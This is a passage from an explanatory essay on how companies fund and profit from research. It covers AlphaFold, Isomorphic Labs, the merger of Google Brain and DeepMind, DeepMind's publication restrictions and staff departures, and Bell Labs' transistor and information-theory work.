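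The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in space. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A cannot be more than 11 from C. DeepMind built this constraint into the network, which updates each pair using the other two sides of every triangle the pair belongs to. The network could have learned the rule from examples, but only 170,000 were available, and building the rule in made that unnecessary.

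A last group of layers turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and turns them in eight rounds. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its result back into the start of the network and repeats the process three times. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is, which helps biologists decide whether to trust it.

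Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 of Google's TPU cores, which was a lot of computing for a university in 2020 but not for Google. DeepMind took the attention mechanism from the wider field, including Google Brain's 2017 transformer paper, which it could have read without being part of Google. AlphaFold 2 also owes a good deal to publicly funded biology. Its training examples came from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. Solving one structure costs about $100,000 by a common estimate, so the archive represents roughly $17 billion of mostly public money.

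Long funding seems to have made the difference. University groups had the same archive and had used related sequences for years, but none came close at CASP14. They had not been able to keep a large team of well-paid engineers and biologists on one problem for four years, through a complete rebuild of a system that had already won. Once DeepMind had described its approach at the contest, David Baker's group at the University of Washington needed only about seven months to build RoseTTAFold, a similar network that was nearly as accurate.

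### Giving the structures away

In July 2021 DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code. It also released about 365,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly every human protein, in a free database run with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later the database held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein whose sequence was known. About 35 per cent of the predictions were highly accurate and another 45 per cent were good enough for many uses. The rest include proteins with few known relatives, which AlphaFold 2 predicts poorly, and chains with no fixed shape.

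Drug companies also need more than an ordinary structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 predicted one static structure for each protein, and did not show how the protein moves, which other molecules bind to it or what a mutation would do.

In October 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half the Nobel Prize in chemistry. Baker received the other half, for designing new proteins. The prize came four years after CASP14, which is very quick for a Nobel.

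Alphabet earned almost nothing directly from AlphaFold. Anyone could download the structures, and from January 2022 companies could use the network free of charge. In Arrow's theory, distributing information freely is close to the ideal use of it, but is also why a company would hesitate to pay for the research that produces it. Alphabet gained prestige, some help with recruiting, and a better position than anyone else to build a business on the next version.

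### Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 as a separate drug-design company, with Hassabis as its chief executive. He gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and, according to Fortune (2026), plans to spend more time at Isomorphic.

Most medicines are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein and change what it does. A drug designer wants to know where a candidate would attach and how tightly. AlphaFold 3, which Isomorphic and Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in May 2024, predicts where, by modelling how a protein fits together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. It relies less on related sequences than AlphaFold 2 and builds the structure differently, starting from a random cloud of atoms and removing the randomness step by step, as image generators do with pictures. On a standard test of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, it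 placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76 per cent of the time. The usual docking program did so about 52 per cent of the time, even though it was given the protein's real shape.

This time DeepMind did not release the code. Researchers could use a website, for non-commercial work only, with a daily limit and a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not test their own drug candidates. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, partly because *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. DeepMind released it for academic use in November 2024. By then several groups had built similar systems from the published description, including the start-up Chai Discovery, which let companies use its version. Withholding the code gave Isomorphic a lead of a few months.

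In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs described IsoDDE, a drug-design system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test using proteins and molecules unlike those in its training data. The system also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind, which helps chemists decide which candidates to make (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). Isomorphic has become more careful about what it shares, publishing some results but keeping IsoDDE to itself.

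Isomorphic Labs' income so far comes from partners. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could bring in up to $2.9 billion if the drugs succeed. They paid $82.5 million at signing, less than 3 per cent of the total. On 19 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another partnership, with MSD, known in the United States as Merck. Isomorphic will design small molecules against a type of cancer, and MSD will supply data and then develop and sell any drug, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

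MSD has what Teece called complementary assets, such as people who can run large clinical trials and a sales force that doctors already know, and it will expect a good share of the profit in return. But Isomorphic is in a better position than EMI was with the scanner or Google was with the transformer, because a drug patent covers a specific molecule, and rivals cannot easily get round it by reading how the molecule was found. Isomorphic also has its own drug programmes in cancer and immune disease, and with enough money it could take them through trials without a partner.

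In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion in a round led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, with Alphabet also investing more. Together with $600 million in 2025 and $2.1 billion in May 2026, that makes $7.7 billion, several times what Alphabet had spent on DeepMind by 2019. Isomorphic has not disclosed its valuation or the size of Alphabet's stake, so outsiders cannot calculate what AlphaFold has been worth to Alphabet on paper.

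No medicine designed by Isomorphic had entered a clinical trial when it announced the new funding. Its results still came from laboratory and animal tests. The company had aimed to start trials by the end of 2025 but then, according to AiSeek, moved the target to the end of 2026. A one-year delay is ordinary in this industry. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials never reach patients, and those that do usually take most of a decade, so Alphabet may not know before the mid-2030s whether AlphaFold has led to a profitable drug.

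## Merging Google Brain with DeepMind and restricting publication, 2023 to 2026

For nine years Google funded two laboratories that worked on many of the same problems. Google Brain was part of Google Research in California, and DeepMind ran itself from London. On 20 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged them into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis.

In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis promised that one team backed by Google's computers would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist, which Pichai described as an "elevated role". Two people inside the company told Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. The rest of Google Research,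 which works on subjects such as algorithms, quantum computing and health, stayed separate under another executive, James Manyika. That February, Alphabet had already moved DeepMind from "other bets" to corporate costs in its accounts, because other Alphabet businesses were now using the laboratory's work.

### Why Google merged them

Dean had asked for something like this in a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources", he told Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. Brain was building large language models, and others in Brain and Google Research were building multimodal models, which handle pictures or sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and its own multimodal model, Flamingo.

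The two laboratories' language models from spring 2022 show the drawbacks of the duplication. In March DeepMind published a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of training computation between model size and training text, and tested its findings by building Chinchilla. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. DeepMind found that N and D should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so the best N for C operations is about √(C/120).

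A week later Google announced PaLM, from the California side, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens of training text. Training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and used only 1.4 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same computation should have gone to a model with about 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens, which would also have been much cheaper to run. One Google laboratory had built the kind of model that the other had just shown to be wasteful. PaLM's successor, in 2023, was smaller and learned from more text.

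Splitting the chips did less harm than one might expect. By the same formula, half the computation is enough to train a model with 71 per cent of the parameters on 71 per cent of the text. That is a disadvantage against a rival that puts all its chips into one model, but by the error formula in DeepMind's study, PaLM would have gained more from following the 20-token rule than from twice the computation at its original ratio of text to parameters. Dean's complaint about scattered people and ideas was therefore at least as strong as his complaint about scattered chips.

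Brain also divided its own share of the chips among its researchers. The host of Latent Space cited a manager who had worked at both OpenAI and Google as saying that OpenAI would bet everything on one model while Google gave everyone a quota. Dean said he would "somewhat agree". The quotas made sense when an important experiment fitted on eight graphics processors, as the transformer's did. Oriol Vinyals, who joined Brain in its early years, says in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* that researchers who ran out of processors used to tell Dean, who would double their capacity by changing a number on an internal website.

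By 2023 that had stopped working. Hassabis told Fortune's editor that "even someone like Google didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Ynetnews' *AI wars* repeats a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the two laboratories had been hostile for years, mostly over ethical oversight, and made peace because each would need enormous computing power to match OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind's founders had been trying to leave Google until 2021.

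The merged team still had to settle differences over remote work and code, according to The Information, and its two halves worked in time zones eight hours apart. The team named its joint model Gemini, Latin for "twins".

In May 2026, Gemini's four leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Noam Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals, gave an interview to The Transcript Desk. Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head of technology, said that how a team was organised had hardly mattered ten years earlier, because the work was exploration, but that each new model had since become a major operation that needed many people working toward the same goal. Shazeer said that one unified team was much better than five small ones. Within three months, Kavukcuoglu was the only one of the four still at Google.

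### The publication rules

In 2017 Google let eight people publish the transformer and its code. By April 2025 DeepMind was delaying some papers for six months and requiring researchers to get several approvals before publishing, according to a Financial Times report described in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The delay applied to papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and so on) that DeepMind considered strategically important. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's seven sources were all current or former DeepMind scientists.

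DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, including ones with sensitive details of Gemini or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on the weaknesses of OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as protecting a lead. One current researcher told the Financial Times, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

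In its reply, DeepMind did not deny the embargo but said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere.

A six-month embargo would have done Google little good in 2017, because OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years after the transformer paper. The same embargo can now give a model an advantage over its immediate rivals, because the lead can change within months, as it did after Gemini 3 took it in November 2025.

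Blocking unflattering results damages science more than delaying useful ones, because a delayed method is eventually published. If DeepMind publishes only the comparisons that Gemini wins, readers get a wrong impression that they cannot correct.

The dispute over what staff may say has since shifted to their contracts. Wilkins (2026) reported in November, in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, that London employees were increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on their public statements. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, some clauses forbid criticism for life. Google says it does not enforce these clauses against former employees and has already changed the contracts for new employees. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too.

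### What other AI companies publish

DeepMind's publication rules look less unusual when compared with the habits of its younger competitors. In July 2026 John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his colleagues posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) on bioRxiv. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"; 许, 2026) describes the preprint in detail. In 2015 Ioannidis was the first to point out publicly that Theranos, a blood-testing company later proved to be a fraud, had published almost no peer-reviewed research.

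This time his group studied all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. They searched for papers on which a company researcher was the first or corresponding author, the two positions that usually go to whoever did or led the work. They found 2,077, of which 1,389 had passed peer review and 688 were preprints. More than half the companies had none. The top 5 per cent, about 16 companies, received over 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 per cent. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more such papers. The unicorns wrote about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

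The count omits blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies announce their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, said it matters more whether a company releases enough code, data or parameters for others to check its work. Many unicorns also sell ordinary software with some AI in it and may have little research to publish. The study does not cover Google, which is not a start-up.

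Weak patent protection helps explain the pressure on Google to publish less. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, said that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, cited the transformer as the standard warning, because Google patented parts of it and nobody paid to use them. When DeepMind published nearly everything, it gave its methods to companies that mostly gave nothing in return.

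### Gemini's lead in 2025 and delays in 2026

The merger seemed to have worked by late 2025, judging by Google's models. Gemini 3 won quick praise that November for its reasoning and coding, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI, whose chatbot had caused Google's "code red" three years earlier, declared its own code red. Alphabet's shares rose about 65 per cent that year. Hassabis said Google had regained the "shipping culture" of 10 to 15 years before.

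Google then fell behind again. In May 2026 it presented its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, and promised to release it the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and was still testing the model in August. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis, said that Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, was behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, which put Google sixth or seventh.

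Three DeepMind engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding. One said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals moved ahead on coding and agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Arrow's monopolist has the same weakness of putting its existing business first.

Calcalist's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini* carries a Reuters report based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Four of the seven blamed bureaucracy for slow releases. Two said that limited computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left work on coding short of resources. The merger was supposed to solve the problems of scarce chips and competing leaders. Google had meanwhile promised TPUs to Anthropic, the company it was trying to catch.

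### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nobody took over his old title, and Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

Dean left the same day, after 27 years, to start Discovery Loop. Vinyals went with him, as did Sanjay Ghemawat, who wrote MapReduce with Dean, and Quoc Le, who had built the cat network and Google's first neural translator. The new company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh a public purpose against profit, and Dean said the team was freer to do that outside a listed company. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps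 down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. The investment gives Alphabet a share in what the company invents, which it did not get when most of the transformer team left.

Google says Hassabis wanted more time for science. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cites reporting that Hassabis had been handing over daily work for a year, but also gives a less favorable account, in which Hassabis had demanded and won more control after an image generator failed badly in 2024. If the second account is right, he was also responsible for the delays that followed.

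Critics disagree about what Hassabis did wrong. Reuters reported that he resisted some projects that might have brought Alphabet more revenue. His biographer Sebastian Mallaby told Axios that the usual complaint is nearly the opposite, that his determination to win the AI race distorts DeepMind's mission. One engineer told Nolan they had never seen him walk around the part of the office where people work on Gemini. Google said he was often in the London office and regularly visited California.

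Many London staff saw the change as a transfer of power to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Google denies this. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay there, and that DeepMind would keep its own leaders and research autonomy.

The denial is accurate about where people are based but less convincing about who makes the decisions. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View in 2025, and control of Gemini moved with him. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. On 6 August, he and Hassabis told staff that several non-technical teams would move into Google's corporate structure. One was the 90-person AI safety and responsibility team, which went to Google's global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup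 sparks fears over AI safety*. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a version of the Reuters report, describes these changes as further eroding DeepMind's independence, which Google had been reducing since 2014.

Google Cloud's managers had been competing with DeepMind for TPUs, and one source told Reuters they expected Kavukcuoglu, who already dealt with them, to ease that competition.

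### How many people have left

Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, has tried to count the departures. According to its figures, published in August 2026 in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), about 12 researchers and advanced engineers joined Google DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, compared with about two in the third quarter of 2026.

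Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", and excluded managers, executives and interns. A count like this misses people who don't describe their jobs online, and gives a new graduate the same weight as a Nobel laureate.

The fall in the ratio of hires to departures from 12 to 2 may be less serious than it sounds. A laboratory that hires 120 people and loses 10 has a ratio of 12. If it later hires 40 and loses 20, the ratio is 2, although departures have only doubled and the laboratory is still growing. The first figure is for the second quarter of 2023, when Google merged its laboratories, and 12 is too high if Zeki counted Brain's staff as people joining DeepMind. Zeki's ratios for other companies are 3 for Meta, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic, but those are for 2025, while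 DeepMind's 2 is for a bad quarter in 2026.

DeepMind probably has more specialists in language models and multimodal systems than it had a year earlier, although their share of its staff is falling. Zeki reports a net loss of these specialists because they made up 19.2 per cent of the past year's leavers and only 15.6 per cent of its joiners. That conclusion doesn't follow, because DeepMind had two joiners per leaver. At that rate, 100 departures would include 19 such specialists and 200 arrivals would include 31.

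The evidence from Europe, the Middle East and Africa is more worrying for Google. Among the companies Zeki follows, DeepMind's share of hires there fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. For years DeepMind had been almost the only place in Europe to do this kind of work, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the French company Mistral now recruit there too, so it was bound to lose some share.

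Of the 29 authors that Zeki counted on the AlphaFold 2 paper, 13 have left. That is about 11 per cent a year over the five years since publication, which is not high for a technology company. But they include John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic in June 2026, the same week that Shazeer went to OpenAI. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed Jumper soon after. DeepMind had also largely broken up the team over the previous year by moving most of the authors to other work, including Gemini, nuclear fusion and Isomorphic Labs.

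Others have left to start companies. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in 2026 after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. Investors put $1.1 billion into its first round and valued the company at $5.1 billion. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on AlphaGo with Silver, left in 2024 to found Reflection AI with Misha Laskin.

### Why they left

DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, and where people went helps to distinguish between them. In the year to August 2026, 25 per cent of those who left went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

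Money is the most plausible explanation for the departures. Meta offered researchers very large pay packages, and Google responded by raising pay and handing out retention bonuses. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares before going public, which Google, public since 2004, could not. One employee described "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 will test this explanation. If the chance to get shares before a flotation was the attraction, fewer people should leave DeepMind for Anthropic afterwards.

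Zeki suggests that the publication rules were the cause, since the figures got worse at about the time DeepMind tightened the rules. But many of those who left went to OpenAI, where only eight people have published much by Ioannidis's measure, and someone who mainly wanted to publish would do better at a university. The rules may have mattered more because they made DeepMind more like its competitors. If researchers can no longer publish freely anywhere in industry, they have less reason to refuse an offer of more money elsewhere.

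A former engineer said something similar about product work, telling Nolan that "anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then found themselves building products for Google. This probably explains why people left to found companies better than why others went to Anthropic or Meta, where the work is also aimed at products. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki, has noticed that research-minded people are now much more likely than usual to start their own companies and bring friends.

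Catching up twice in four years also strained employees. One engineer reported working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that constant crunch burns people out. In February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who came out of retirement to work on AI, had called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity.

In February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. London staff began a campaign for union recognition in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June and named the Pentagon deal as the trigger.

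This was plainly why a few people, like Turner, left. It cannot explain most of the departures, because many of those who left went to OpenAI, which had signed a similar agreement. Anthropic refused and lost Pentagon business as a result, so its popularity fits this explanation as well as the one about shares. Zeki's data cannot distinguish between the two.

Nolan interviewed a handful of anonymous staff, and unhappy people are more likely to talk to a reporter, which limits what can be concluded from these figures.

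### Gemini after the reorganisation

Two days after the August announcement, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP [Google Cloud Platform] is Cooking*, called DeepMind a long-term failure that was benefiting Google Cloud in the short term. But less than three months later, on 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, nine points above Google's previous model, though only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026).

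Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026).

| Date | Google's model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Briefly ahead of all rivals |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind five or six other companies |
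| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

The August reorganisation contributed little to this recovery. Google had already said it was training Gemini 4, and Hassabis mentioned the model in his farewell note to staff, 12 weeks before Carbon reached the top. Most of the work happened under the old leadership, while Dean and Vinyals were still there.

The 2023 merger may have helped Google build better models. Before it, neither laboratory had offered the public a model as good as GPT-4, and since then Google has twice had the best model in the world. But Alphabet's spending on data centres and other equipment also doubled in the year to autumn 2026, and either laboratory might have managed something similar alone with more money.

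A single project also has a single set of priorities, so when Gemini's leaders undervalued coding in 2025, Google had no second laboratory that might have pursued it. The transformer came partly from the kind of overlap that Dean complained about in his memo, with several Google groups, including DeepMind, trying different ways to translate without recurrence. Such overlap was practical when an experiment needed one machine for a few days.

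Google may not need the best model. As a coding agent, Neon scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 at around half the cost per task. Hill-Smith had told Nolan in August that Anthropic and OpenAI have to win on models because they sell little else, while Google could do very well from third place because it has its own chips, cloud and applications.

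## Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

Google funded its laboratories from search advertising, much as AT&T funded Bell Labs from Americans' telephone bills. In the mid-1950s AT&T controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of the local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its local operating companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, which built what Bell Labs designed. AT&T and Western Electric had formed the laboratory in 1925, and each owned half of it (Wikipedia, *Nokia Bell Labs*). The whole group was called the Bell System.

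### How callers paid for research

*Western Electric* explains that the operating companies paid AT&T under contracts that went back to the original licences on Alexander Graham Bell's patents. AT&T spent part of that money on research. Western Electric paid to develop the products it would make and recovered the cost in its prices.

Regulators limited what the Bell System could charge, and their method suited research. Roughly, they allowed

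revenue = running costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

Suppose the company has running costs of $4 billion, capital of $10 billion and an allowed return of 7 per cent. It may collect $4.7 billion, of which $700 million is profit. If it spends another $100 million on research, it may collect $4.8 billion, and its profit does not change. If the research later cuts running costs by $300 million, the allowed revenue falls to $4.5 billion and the profit is still $700 million.

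AT&T therefore lost little when research failed and kept little when it succeeded, apart from what it earned before regulators next reviewed its prices. Real regulation, by a federal commission and dozens of state ones, was slower and messier than this. But the arrangement removed most of the risk that Arrow thought would discourage companies from doing research. A 1998 MIT Technology Review article on the laboratory called the arrangement a "research tax" on every phone call and sale.

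The tax was small, at 20 to 30 cents on a $10 monthly bill, because research and development took 2 to 3 per cent of the Bell System's revenue from 1966 to 1982. The total was still large because the Bell System was so big. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts its 1974 revenue at $145.5 billion in 2020 dollars, which implies a research and development budget of roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year in the same dollars.

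| Year | Bell System revenue | Bell Labs staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $3.2 billion | 6,000 |
| 1955 | $5.3 billion | 10,000 |
| 1960 | $7.3 billion | 12,000 |
| 1965 | $11 billion | 15,000 |

By 1982 Bell Labs had more than 25,000 staff, about 3,300 of them with doctorates, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, an article from the time of the break-up. Most of the staff developed telephone equipment. MIT Technology Review put the research side at about 1,300 of 24,000 people in 1998 and said it had always been a small part of the laboratory. Even so, about one in a hundred scientists and engineers in the United States worked at Bell Labs in 1950.

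When Bell Labs opened, nobody knew which sciences would matter for telephones. Harold Arnold, its first head of research, listed physics, chemistry and mathematics, but also physiology and psychology. A federal investigation in 1934 found that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was using only 4,225 of them.

In *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories*, Noll (2015) credits the laboratory's success to talented people from many disciplines, managers who had been engineers or scientists, and stable funding. Noll worked there and is fond of the place, but at least the stable funding is easy to confirm.

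### The transistor

Telephone signals fade as they travel, so long-distance lines needed amplifiers, and exchanges needed switches to connect callers. Before the transistor, the switches were mechanical and the amplifiers were vacuum tubes, which were large, used a lot of power and burned out. Mervin Kelly, who ran research at Bell Labs, wanted to do both jobs with a solid material that had no moving parts and wouldn't burn out. In 1945 he set up a solid-state physics group, with the physicist William Shockley as one of its two heads.

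Shockley's first idea was to control the current through a thin layer of semiconductor, a material that conducts better than glass but worse than metal, by applying an external electric field. This did not work, and in 1946 John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. He and the experimenter Walter Brattain spent much of the next two years studying surfaces.

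In December 1947 Brattain glued gold foil around the edge of a plastic wedge and slit the foil at the tip with a razor blade, making two contacts about a twentieth of a millimetre apart. He pressed them against a piece of germanium, and a small current through one contact controlled a larger current through the other. On 23 December the group showed the device to their managers by speaking through it, and Brattain noted that it had increased the power of the signal about eighteen times. Within weeks Shockley designed a sturdier version, the junction transistor, and the group had it working by 1951.

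Bell Labs filed for patents on the transistor in June 1948 and announced the invention shortly afterwards. It then taught other companies how to make transistors. It held a meeting in September 1951 for people working on military uses, and a nine-day symposium in April 1952 for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, 2021). Bell published the symposium's contents as a set of books, which engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". This teaching mattered because patents often leave out the practical knowledge needed to make an invention work.

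More than 30 companies then took licences. Each paid a non-refundable advance of $25,000 against future royalties. At the 1950 rate of 5 per cent, that covered the royalties on the first $500,000 of transistor sales, and at the 2 per cent rate introduced in 1953 it covered those on the first $1.25 million. Bell charged no royalty on hearing aids, in memory of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people. The advances totalled somewhat more than $750,000, about what the Bell System took in from its customers in two hours.

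Much of the profit from transistors went to licensees and former employees:

- **Sony**, then a struggling young company, took a licence in 1953. By 1957 it had brought out a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units.
- **Texas Instruments** hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs to mass-produce transistors and grew into one of the largest chip makers.
- **Jack Kilby** attended the 1952 course for his employer, Centralab, and later co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one piece of material, at Texas Instruments.
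- **William Shockley** left to found his own company in California. Eight of his staff soon walked out to start Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of those eight later founded Intel.

One of the two was Gordon Moore, who said that the government's antitrust suit against AT&T had allowed the industry "to really get started". The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and Bell's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices for licences. Bell also had a technical motive, since Jack Morton, who led the work on producing transistors, expected it to learn from the other manufacturers. Internal memos from a decade later record the hope that "everyone would profit from the advances, especially the Bell System".

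Nagler and colleagues tested whether the licensing led to more follow-on inventions. They compared 72 of Bell's transistor patents with other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations before 1952. Later patents have to cite the earlier ones they build on, so citations are a rough count of follow-on inventions. From 1953, Bell's patents each received about 0.2 more citations a year than expected from the comparison group, which received 0.15, a rise of about 135 per cent. The rise was no larger after 1956, when the licences became free, so access seems to have mattered more than price.

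That percentage is uncertain. Watzinger and colleagues had found a rise of 52 per cent, using a broader definition of a transistor patent and a matched sample of 204. No other patent from the period closely resembles the transistor's, and Nagler and colleagues acknowledge that the licensing may only have brought forward inventions that would have come anyway. Both studies found that citations rose sharply in the year after the symposium.

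AT&T gained from the transistor mainly by using it. Transistors made it possible to send calls as digital signals, which Bell began doing in 1962, and to replace mechanical exchanges with electronic ones, from 1965. Physics Today reported in 1976 on one of the largest, the No. 4 ESS. Bruce Hannay, the laboratory's vice-president for research, said that a company with a smaller commitment to research could never have developed it, and that the British Post Office had needed help from five companies with a much smaller system.

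Noahpinion argues that Bell captured "very, very little" of the transistor's total value. That must be right as a share of the total, which now includes the value of every computer and phone. But AT&T ran the world's largest telephone network, so cheaper, more reliable equipment was worth a great deal to it. Because of how regulators set prices, a good part of that gain then went to callers.

### Information theory

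In July 1948, within weeks of announcing the transistor, Bell Labs began to publish "A Mathematical Theory of Communication", by the mathematician Claude Shannon, in its own technical journal. Shannon showed how to measure information without regard to what it means. If a source sends symbols with probabilities p, the average information in each symbol, in bits, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin gives 1 bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten gives only about 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. A thousand tosses of that coin can in principle be recorded in about 470 bits.

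Shannon also found the greatest rate at which a noisy line can carry information with as few errors as one likes:

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

W is the range of frequencies the line carries, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a limit of 3,000 × 9.97, or about 29,900 bits per second. Engineers had assumed that they had to send more slowly to get fewer errors. Shannon proved that below the limit a clever enough code could give them both speed and accuracy, though his proof did not provide a practical code. By the mid-1990s modems on good telephone lines reached 33,600 bits per second, which was close to the limit for those lines.

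AT&T could not patent Shannon's theorem and earned nothing directly from it. Its engineers could use the theorem to calculate how far each line fell short of its limit, but so could everyone else's. The theory now underlies mobile phones, compressed music and deep-space communication. Shannon's paper also included sentences generated by picking each word according to how often it follows the one before, which makes the paper a precursor of the language models that Google and OpenAI build.

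### The 1956 consent decree

The 1949 suit aimed to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department objected because Bell Labs had worked on radar and about a thousand other military projects during the war and still ran an important nuclear weapons laboratory. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked AT&T to propose concessions that would cause it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents. Its shares gained about 11 per cent relative to those of other large companies around the time of the talks, so investors evidently did not expect the offer to harm the company.

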